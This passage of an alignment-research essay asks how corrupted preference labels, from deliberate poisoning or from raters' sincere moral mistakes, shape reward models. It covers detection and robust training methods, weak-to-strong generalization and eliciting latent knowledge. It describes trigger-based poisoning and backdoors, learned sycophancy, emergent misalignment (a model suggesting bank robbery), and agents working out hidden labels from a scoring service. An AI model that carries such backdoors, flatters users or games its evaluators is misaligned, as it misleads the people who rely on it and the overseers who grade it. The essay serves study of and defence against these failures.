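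Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern debts to relatives, and that raters preferred the dishonest answer in 60% of them. A developer tests the reward model on 8,552 further comparisons from the same raters, the size of HH-RLHF's test set. About 86 of these concern debts to relatives. A model that has learned the mistake matches the raters' choices on 60% of the 86, while one that scores honest answers higher matches them on 40%, so the mistaken model's overall accuracy is 0.2 points higher. If the test labels were sound and favoured the honest answer three times in four, the mistaken model would score only about half a point lower than the honest one, which is roughly the chance error in an accuracy figure based on 8,552 pairs.

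Corruption tied to a trigger is just as hard to see if the test prompts don't contain the trigger. In most of Fu and colleagues' PoisonBench results, the corrupted model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed within two points of the uncorrupted model's.

Random flips are also hard to detect. Wu used unflipped test labels to measure the 0.9-point loss of accuracy at 10% flips, but a developer's test labels would contain errors at the same rate as the training labels. Measured accuracy would then fall by about four points, from roughly 67% to 63%. The developer would see only the 63%, which is ordinary for this dataset.

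Wu recounts that a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### Tests that detect random flips

Wu also tried two more sensitive tests. One checks for systematic differences in rankings between several models trained on the flipped labels and several trained on unflipped ones. With five training runs, it detected every corruption rate from 10% up. The other, McNemar's test, compares one suspect model with one clean model, using only the test pairs that just one of them ranks correctly. It detected 10% corruption in 16 of 25 trials, and higher rates in every trial.

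The 64% is about as expected. With 10% of labels flipped, the two models disagree on about 970 of the 8,552 test pairs. If flips did no harm, each model would be right on about half of these, and their totals would typically differ by about 31. A loss of 0.9 points of accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 77, which is usually but not always large enough to stand out.

Both tests require extra training runs or a model known to be clean, and as Wu says, developers normally have neither. The tests also show only that two models differ, not which one is better. They would flag a model retrained on labels from wiser raters just as they would flag one retrained on labels from worse raters.

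### Filters and corrected losses

A developer could instead try to remove bad labels without identifying exactly which ones are wrong. Gao and colleagues discarded comparisons in which their gold reward model gave the two responses similar scores. When errors fell mostly on these close pairs, discarding every pair on which the model was less than 80% confident consistently improved the trained policy, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Very strict filtering made results worse because it left too little data.

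The filter evidently ignored the labels, since comparing them with the gold model's judgments would have exposed every error. It also relied on the gold model, which defined the correct labels. A developer, who has no gold model, would have to estimate confidence with a model trained on the raters' labels, and that model would learn any mistake most raters share. If nine in ten raters excuse unpaid debts to relatives, the filter would keep those comparisons as some of the most reliable in the dataset.

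Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. A larger KL penalty $\beta$ generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse. This makes sense because random flips already act like a larger $\beta$.

A different approach keeps all the data and corrects the loss. Robust DPO, or rDPO, assumes that every label had the same chance $e$ of being reversed, and replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

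$$\ell_{e}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) \;-\; e\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

The second term is the loss the model would have if the label were reversed. If the assumption holds, the corrected loss on flipped data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean data. In effect, the method inverts the earlier formula for random flips to recover the true preference, $p = (p'-e)/(1-2e)$.

The correction can backfire if raters share a mistake. Suppose a developer assumes that 10% of labels are random slips. Raters prefer the honest answer in 40% of the comparisons about relatives, and the correction lowers this to 37.5%. The margin moves from −0.41 to −0.51, further in favour of the dishonest answer. The formula always moves preferences away from an even split, so it strengthens whichever side has the majority.

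Fu and colleagues tested rDPO on Llama-2-7B with reversed labels tied to a trigger, a pattern that also violates rDPO's assumption. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. The table shows how the scores differ from those of a model trained on clean labels.

| Method | Fall in helpfulness, with trigger | Fall in harmlessness, with trigger | Change in helpfulness, without trigger |
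|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |

rDPO did no better than DPO on helpfulness and slightly better on harmlessness. IPO was the most resistant of the five methods in the benchmark, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting. But its helpfulness on ordinary prompts changed by 21 points (last column), far more than DPO's. The benchmark reports only the size of this change, not its direction. If helpfulness fell, IPO may have spread the damage across all prompts rather than prevented it, though that would at least make the damage easier to notice.

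### A guarantee against chosen flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (October 2026) asked in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* how to limit the harm if an adversary chooses which labels to flip. They used the same simplified form of DPO as the earlier calculation of the fewest flips that could make an attack succeed. In this form, each flipped label shifts the slope of the training loss by a fixed amount. The size of that shift, $s_i$, is $\beta$ times the distance between the two responses' features. It is the same whichever way the label points, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are wrong.

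Their method, Trim-K, needs an upper limit $K$ on the number of wrong labels and discards the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove that wherever the adversary places up to $K$ flips among $N$ comparisons, the slope under Trim-K differs from the slope of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

$$b + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}, \qquad \text{where} \quad b \;\le\; \frac{K\,\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}$$

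Here $b$ is the distortion that trimming would cause even if every label were right, $\delta$ is the largest shift that any remaining comparison could cause, and $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest shift overall. If training also stays within a bounded region, the final policy stays within a fixed distance of the clean one.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Under DPO with no defence, $K$ flips can shift the slope by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, which is one of the terms in the limit on $b$. Trimming therefore gives a better guarantee only if $b$ is well below that limit, which requires training on the discarded comparisons to have much the same effect as training on the rest.

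Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the flips fell on the comparisons with the largest $s_i$, the divergence was 0.155 under DPO, 0.018 under Trim-K and 0.064 under the softer version. This attack suited Trim-K almost perfectly, because the method discarded the comparisons that the attack had corrupted.

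When the flips were instead aimed at a particular target policy, the gains were much smaller. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting point, the two methods reduced the divergence by 9% and 5% compared with DPO under the same penalty. With fewer flips, the harm from discarding good data could exceed the benefit. The policies in the main tests were simple formulas over 384 fixed text features, and the proofs don't extend to full language models.

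For sincere mistakes, the main obstacle is setting $K$. The guarantee fails if a developer sets it too low, and the method discards more sound comparisons than necessary if it is too high. The method also discards the comparisons whose responses differ most, which may include some of the clearest examples of good and bad advice.

### Looking inside the reward model

The methods so far treat the reward model as a black box. *SAFER* instead examines what the model responds to. The study trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. It then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea.

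This gave 16,384 features. The researchers looked for those that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept the 32 with the top rating. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

They scored every comparison with the 32 features and removed the ones in which the preferred response looked least safe relative to the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of safety test pairs that each model ranked correctly after retraining.

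| Data removed | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4%, at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4%, chosen with features | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| 10%, chosen with features | 93.4 | 95.8 |

The gains are small, but accuracy on ordinary chat also rose slightly when the researchers removed 4% of the comparisons. Removing 4% gave the best results, probably because removing more also discards unusual but informative comparisons.

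This method relies on the raters' own labels, so it is not a fully independent check on them. GPT-4o judged which features were relevant to safety, but the labels determined whether each one counted for or against a response. A feature that was more active in preferred responses counted as safe. If most raters had preferred cruel replies, a feature for cruelty would have counted in a response's favour, and the method would have removed comparisons in which the kinder reply won.

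The highest-ranked feature illustrates the difficulty. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, but its reported score implies that it was more active in the responses raters preferred. Perhaps a good refusal tends to name the harm it is refusing to help with. Someone who saw only the description could easily have associated the feature with the responses raters rejected.

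### Penalising a known bias

If a developer already knows which bias to look for, the mathematics of the repair is simple. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. It applies only when the user holds a false belief and the response agrees with it:

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $s$ is the strength of optimisation, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights that training gives to agreeing and correcting responses. Training multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by $m_1/m_0$. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of agreeing responses multiplies those odds by $e^{-s\lambda}$, and the two effects cancel when $\lambda = \lambda^*$.

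In the earlier example of a 60 to 40 preference for agreement, the penalty is 0.41. It keeps the policy agreeing 30% of the time after training, instead of the 49% it would otherwise reach at strength 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to what training would have produced without the penalty. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else the raters taught. But the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

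A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. They haven't tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

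Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a response can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. A policy under strong optimisation may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Someone also has to decide which beliefs are false. Trivia questions have an answer key, but for the brother's loan, the developer would have to settle the moral question first.

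Hahm and colleagues tried more general remedies on their model that had learned to mention AI in its better replies. These remedies don't require anyone to name the bias. InfoRM limits how much information the reward model retains about a response, in the hope that it drops irrelevant features. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial comparisons designed to separate relevant content from incidental features. The table shows the results under PPO. A win rate of 0.50 would mean no improvement over the starting policy.

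| Reward model | Highest share of replies mentioning AI | Win rate against starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.90 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The starting share was 0.19, so the bias grew under all three methods. The two that slowed its growth also lost much of the improvement in quality. Under best-of-N, none of the three made much difference.

Repeated rounds of feedback worked better, but slowly. In each round, Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank new replies from the best policy so far, added the comparisons to the data, and retrained from the original starting point. The second and third rounds hardly helped, and only the fifth strongly suppressed the bias. By then, both replies in nearly every new comparison mentioned AI, so choosing between them couldn't reward the mention. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

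This suggests a more direct repair, which is to collect pairs that share the suspect feature but differ in quality, such as two equally warm replies of which only one is honest. But a developer has to suspect warmth before collecting such pairs. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem automatically by looking for prompts whose replies fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. However, it had a false positive rate of 56% when used to identify the individual prompts that set off the bias.

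### Auditing the raters

Auditors can also examine the people who supply the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed a framework for this in July 2026, to test their hypothesis about distressing material. An auditor with rater records could check whether preferences drift during a shift or after a run of upsetting prompts. If those records aren't available, the auditor could look for sudden changes in the labels over time.

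The framework also explains why a large workforce offers little protection. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

As of the September 2026 revision, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had not tried the framework on real data. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of an open model on 200 prompts to check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. The pilot could not link that language to raters' working conditions, and the most direct test needs records that only companies and their contractors hold. Even a successful audit would find only judgments that change with a rater's state, so it would miss a rater who excuses debts to relatives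 whether rested or exhausted.

### When most raters are wrong

All of these methods need a source of correct answers. Filtering relies on the majority of labels. Corrected losses and trimming rely on assumptions about how errors arise or how many there are. Statistical tests, feature inspection and penalties need an outside standard, such as a clean model, a trusted judge or a list of false beliefs.

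If most raters are wrong about a moral question, following the majority won't correct the error, and the assumptions about errors are hard to check. In the example, raters prefer the honest answer in 40% of comparisons about relatives. The labels would look the same if raters preferred honesty 80% of the time and two-thirds of the labels had been reversed by accident. Nobody can tell from those labels alone whether they reflect the raters' considered view or many accidental reversals, or whether the considered view is right.

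Comparing labels across subjects can help developers find corrupted feedback. If the same raters favour honesty three times in four about debts to strangers, but less often about debts to relatives, the difference is a reason to examine the labels about relatives. It doesn't prove that those labels are wrong. The exception may be justified, because money between relatives is sometimes really a gift.

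The remaining option is to check the reward model against an outside standard, which can take only a few comparisons. Suppose a developer has 20 comparisons about debts to relatives with labels that are known to be sound. A reward model that ranks three-quarters of such pairs correctly would get ten or fewer right only about 1% of the time, while one that had learned the reverse would typically get about five. It is harder to think of testing that subject, as OpenAI failed to do with sycophancy before releasing its GPT-4o update, and to find judges who don't share the mistake. What qualifies someone to supply those 20 labels is as much a moral question as a technical one.

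Better ways of asking might also change what the majority says. Wu recommends checking raters' choices for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose, but didn't test whether either produces better labels. Either might help raters who pick the kinder-sounding answer without much thought. But raters who sincerely believe that relatives needn't be repaid could state that belief as their criterion and apply it consistently.

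## Is a poisoned label like a sincere moral mistake?

Suppose a saboteur and a sincere rater both choose the reply saying that the brother needn't be repaid. The saboteur wants to spoil the model, while the rater believes that debts between relatives lapse. Both records contain the same prompt, replies and label, and the training loss depends only on these. Two datasets with identical records will therefore produce the same model, apart from chance differences between training runs, even if the people who labelled them had different intentions.

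This argument is sound and is the main reason to apply poisoning results to moral mistakes. But it applies only when the labels are the same, and saboteurs and sincere raters usually get different labels wrong. In Rando and Tramèr's data, the labels favored the more harmful response whenever the trigger phrase appeared, however harmful that response was. Hardly anyone's moral views would produce that pattern. A rater who thinks people needn't repay relatives would still reject a reply that told the user to forge a receipt. The comparison therefore depends on whether sincere mistakes form the same patterns as planted errors.

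### Three moral mistakes and their counterparts

A tired rater's slip is close to a random label flip. A prejudice about one group is closer to patterned corruption, because the wrong labels all involve that group. An error that nearly a whole society shares, such as accepting slavery where it was customary, would produce a corruption rate near 100% on the questions it affects.

Suppose raters with a clear view of a question prefer the better answer 80% of the time, and raters with the mistaken view prefer it 20% of the time. The earlier formula for flipped labels then gives these results.

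| Mistake | Observed preference for the better answer | Reward margin | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on 10% of all labels | 74% | 1.05 | Weaker preferences, same ranking |
| Prejudice held by 30% of raters | 62% | 0.49 | Much weaker preference for fair answers about that group |
| Prejudice held by 60% of raters | 44% | −0.24 | Narrow preference for unfair answers about that group |
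| Error held by 95% of raters | 23% | −1.21 | Firm preference for the worse answer |

The evidence for the top row is good, because several experiments flipped labels at random and found roughly this effect. But some slips may not be random. If tired raters start to favour longer or more soothing replies, their mistakes are a form of rater bias.

The rows on prejudice are based more on the formula than on experiments. Dutta and colleagues showed that models can learn to treat a group of prompts differently because of a natural feature, in their case angry remarks. A person's name or dialect could presumably have the same effect. But nearly all such experiments reversed every label in the affected group, so they didn't test the mixture of labels that a prejudice shared by 30 or 60% of raters would produce.

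The bottom row most closely matches the trigger experiments. Based on those experiments, we would expect a model to learn the error confidently, and we would not expect extra labels from the same society to help.

### When nobody agrees which label is wrong

Experimenters know which labels they reversed, but people often disagree about which moral label is right. Training works the same way in both cases, fitting whatever labels it gets. The disagreement makes it harder to measure or repair the damage, and it also means that labels on contested questions will usually be mixed.

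*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) studied disagreement of this kind in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Annotators had marked which moral concerns each text expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Some labels looked like plain mistakes, such as marking the slogan "no justice, no peace" as expressing degradation or as having no moral content. Other disagreements seemed to come from the annotators' own views. One tweet welcomed the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, and its labels depended on whether the annotator sided with the police.

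The researchers tried two ways of cleaning the data. Removing the texts with the most disagreement among annotators improved a classifier's performance on the tweets, helped slightly on Reddit and didn't help on the news articles. Removing individual labels that differed from the labels on similar texts helped on all three. They cleaned the data before setting aside the test examples, so the cleaning probably made the test easier too.

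The second method treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of error. That is reasonable for careless clicks, but someone who recognised an injustice before everyone else would also disagree with the majority. The method would discard that person's labels and keep the majority's mistaken ones.

Moral labels therefore differ from planted ones less than the objection implies. Some moral labels are wrong by almost anyone's standard, and the poisoning results apply directly to those. For the rest, we can use the experiments to predict how far a model will move towards the raters' view, but not to judge whether that move is a mistake.

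### When most raters share the mistake

Moral errors are more worrying than the experiments suggest because most of a workforce can share them, while saboteurs are usually few. A saboteur can control the label on every example that contains a secret phrase, but the phrase appears nowhere else. A widely shared moral belief also shapes the test labels, the example answers that models imitate and the pretraining text. Sanderson and colleagues found that errors in two stages can do far more harm together than separately.

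A model trained on a majority's judgments may also learn only which answer is common. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,190 human answers about whether ways of dividing resources were fair. On one type of question, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, became more accurate because it switched from mostly answering "no" to always answering "yes". It had learned the usual answer and no longer separated fair divisions from unfair ones. The training set was small, so the failure isn't very surprising, but anyone who looked only at agreement with people would have counted it as progress.

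### What pretraining already contains

A model is pretrained on a great deal of moral argument before it is trained on any rater's labels, and some of that text may contain a better view than the raters hold. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models represent moral distinctions internally in ways that resemble human judgments, even without explicit moral training. It also cites evidence that these representations are brittle, and that training mostly on English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Pretraining is therefore a more promising safeguard against a mistake specific to one group of raters than against one that is also common in books and websites.

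Later training can override a correct answer learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and swapped "yes" and "no" in the correct answers. Models given examples only in the prompt did badly with the swapped labels, but fine-tuned models did much better.

Pretraining a model to be better aligned didn't meaningfully protect it from the effects of fine-tuning on harmful advice either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, one of which was designed to be better aligned. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, all four gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

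However, the original knowledge can survive inside the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false. Mistaken feedback may likewise change what a model answers about a debt without erasing what it learned earlier. But someone training such a probe on moral questions would need moral answers they already trusted.

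### Can a model correct its teachers?

The best-known test of whether a model can outgrow its teachers' mistakes is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The OpenAI researchers used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. They trained the teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the student on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

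$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. But on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of it and almost never more than 20%. This second result is more relevant here because the task is closest to ordinary preference training.

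Four of the 22 tasks came from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions such as whether an excuse is valid or a statement is just. Burns and colleagues hid the task names in their plots, so they published no separate result for ethics. Such a result would also have been limited, because the ETHICS answer key is made up of human moral judgments. A student that recovered the whole gap would have matched the people who wrote the key, including any mistakes they shared.

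The kind of error made a large difference. In a simplified test with science questions, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed how easily the student could predict them. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on the teacher when it could easily reproduce the teacher's errors. In an extreme version on the language tasks, they added the teacher's answer to every prompt, and average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

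This evidence suggests that a model can correct errors caused by a teacher's tiredness far more easily than errors caused by prejudice. Encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors. But those students had never learned to predict what small models would say, whereas language models do learn to predict what people say, including their moral opinions. Human prejudices may therefore be much easier to copy. The researchers acknowledge this difference.

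They also tried a training loss that encourages the student to trust its own judgment:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly predictions fit a set of answers. $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the teacher's label, $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to a firm yes or no, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that rounded prediction. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this loss raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On a moral question, the same loss would reinforce the model's existing answer, so it would help only if pretraining had already given the model a better answer than the raters'.

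Later work has made large gains, mainly where correct answers are available. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that strong models overfit their teachers' wrong labels, and that filtering those labels out can leave questions too poor to teach difficult material. They recovered the whole gap for some models on mathematics by improving both the labels and the questions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that worked reasoning from much weaker models can improve a stronger model's general reasoning.

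Theory gives less reason to expect that collecting more labels will be enough. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) derives that a student's performance approaches its teacher's in the long run unless something constrains the training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses that it matters whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly, which is hard to establish for a disputed moral question.

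*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports the largest gain on preference data. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine Claude agents then found a method that recovered 97% within five days. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

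The agents' results are impressive evidence that better methods exist, but the agents spent about 800 hours in total searching with feedback from an answer key. They had no direct access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and they used the scores to work out some of the hidden labels. Nobody has a comparable key for moral questions on which most raters are wrong.

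### Learning what is true or what raters will say

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why a model might copy its teachers even if it has information that contradicts them. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The developers train part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about what happened, using answers from people who have seen the video. The reporter could become a direct translator, which puts the system's information into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say.

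If people always answer the training questions correctly, the two reporters fit the data equally well. But when a thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes too.

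A reward model can likewise learn to score either how good a reply is or how much raters will like it. When raters prefer the dishonest answer about debts to relatives, a model that predicts their preference gets a lower loss than one that judges honesty correctly. Random errors give no such advantage, since neither kind of model can predict them. This explains why Burns and colleagues' student models could overcome random errors but not errors that were easy to copy.

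Christiano and colleagues think there are promising ways to tolerate imperfect data. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, or train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They could also recheck the few examples that most affect what the model learns. A critic might well help a rater who hasn't thought about the brother's side of the loan, but it would help less if the rater had heard the arguments and was still sure that relatives needn't repay.

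*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* deliberately uses questions with straightforward answers, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers independent of what people think. If moral questions have no such answers, the distinction remains, because raters' quick labels can still differ from what the same people would conclude after careful thought. But it becomes much harder to say what a direct translator should translate.

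Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found answers to yes-no questions by looking for a pattern of internal activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Their method needed no labels and stayed accurate when prompts encouraged wrong answers. But this kind of consistency alone can't identify the better of two moral views, because the view that relatives must be repaid and the view that they needn't be are each consistent.

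### Reasons and coherent views

Sincere raters usually have reasons for their judgments, while saboteurs don't need any. A preference label doesn't record those reasons, so they can affect training only through the labels a rater chooses or the content of the preferred replies.

A rater's reasons may also be less firmly connected to the judgment than they seem. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people defended moral and political positions opposite to the ones they had just chosen. In one, secretly reversing people's answers even changed how they intended to vote. Still, a rater with a real principle will probably make the same mistake each time and judge other matters soundly. A model can more easily learn such a mistake as an exception, though sound labels on similar cases may also counteract it.

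Coherence may affect how far a mistake spreads. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad answers in one subject makes it behave badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank.

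The OpenAI team got a similar effect by training a reasoning model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The grader supplied only a score, as a reward model does, so wrong scores alone can cause broad harm. But when the team trained models on natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or training had left it slightly incoherent. Sincere human errors may therefore spread less than the machine-written bad advice did.

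In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether the spread depends on what the model already treats as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. With the arithmetic data, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on mildly wrong answers, and over 60% were after training on the most absurd ones.

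They then taught the model false versions of 12 facts from the news in two ways. Some training examples came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. Others came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The story-based examples caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Probes of the trained model's internal activity suggested that these examples also replaced the true version more fully. With the instructed examples, the trained model became more misaligned the more strongly its internal activity still favoured the truth.

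A sincere moral mistake is probably more like the coherent story, because it fits with the person's other beliefs and with arguments in the pretraining text. If so, poisoning experiments may lead us to overestimate how much a moral mistake would damage the rest of a model's behaviour and underestimate how firmly the model would learn the mistake itself. A better view in the pretraining text could then do harm as well as good, since labels that contradict it might cause wider misbehaviour. These are only predictions, because the experiment concerned facts and trained the model on written answers instead of preferences.

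### Tests with wrong moral labels

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on labels from people who sincerely hold a mistaken moral view with one trained on planted labels. The nearest test of moral labels is *Histoires Morales*, but its training favoured immoral actions in general, and a decent person with one mistaken belief wouldn't judge that way.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of wrong advice in training data and measured what it calls moral alignment. In finance, health and law, clear effects appeared only when more than three-quarters of the advice was wrong, and there was no effect in coding. The correct and incorrect advice covered the same subjects, so the result fits the view that correct examples protect a model when they concern the same kind of case. But the wrong answers were bad professional advice rather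 than mistaken moral judgments.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could find a moral question that divides people, collect comparisons from each side, and train one model on each set. They could then artificially reverse the same number of labels on that question and check whether the resulting model behaves like the one trained on sincere disagreement. Nobody would have to decide which side is right.

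### Answers a rule can check

Developers can avoid raters' mistakes when a program can check the answer. Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO, a method often used for such training, because they consider it robust to poisoned preferences. But that robustness must depend on where the reward comes from. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO with an AI judge, the judge's instructions affected how often the model agreed inappropriately. The OpenAI team's inaccurate grader did much worse damage without any preference labels.

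A program can check only a few parts of most moral questions. It could verify that a reply about the brother's loan quotes a real law or tells the user to mention the debt, but someone first has to decide that mentioning the debt is right. If that person shares the raters' mistake, the program will reward the wrong answer every time, whereas human raters would occasionally have given a dissenting label.
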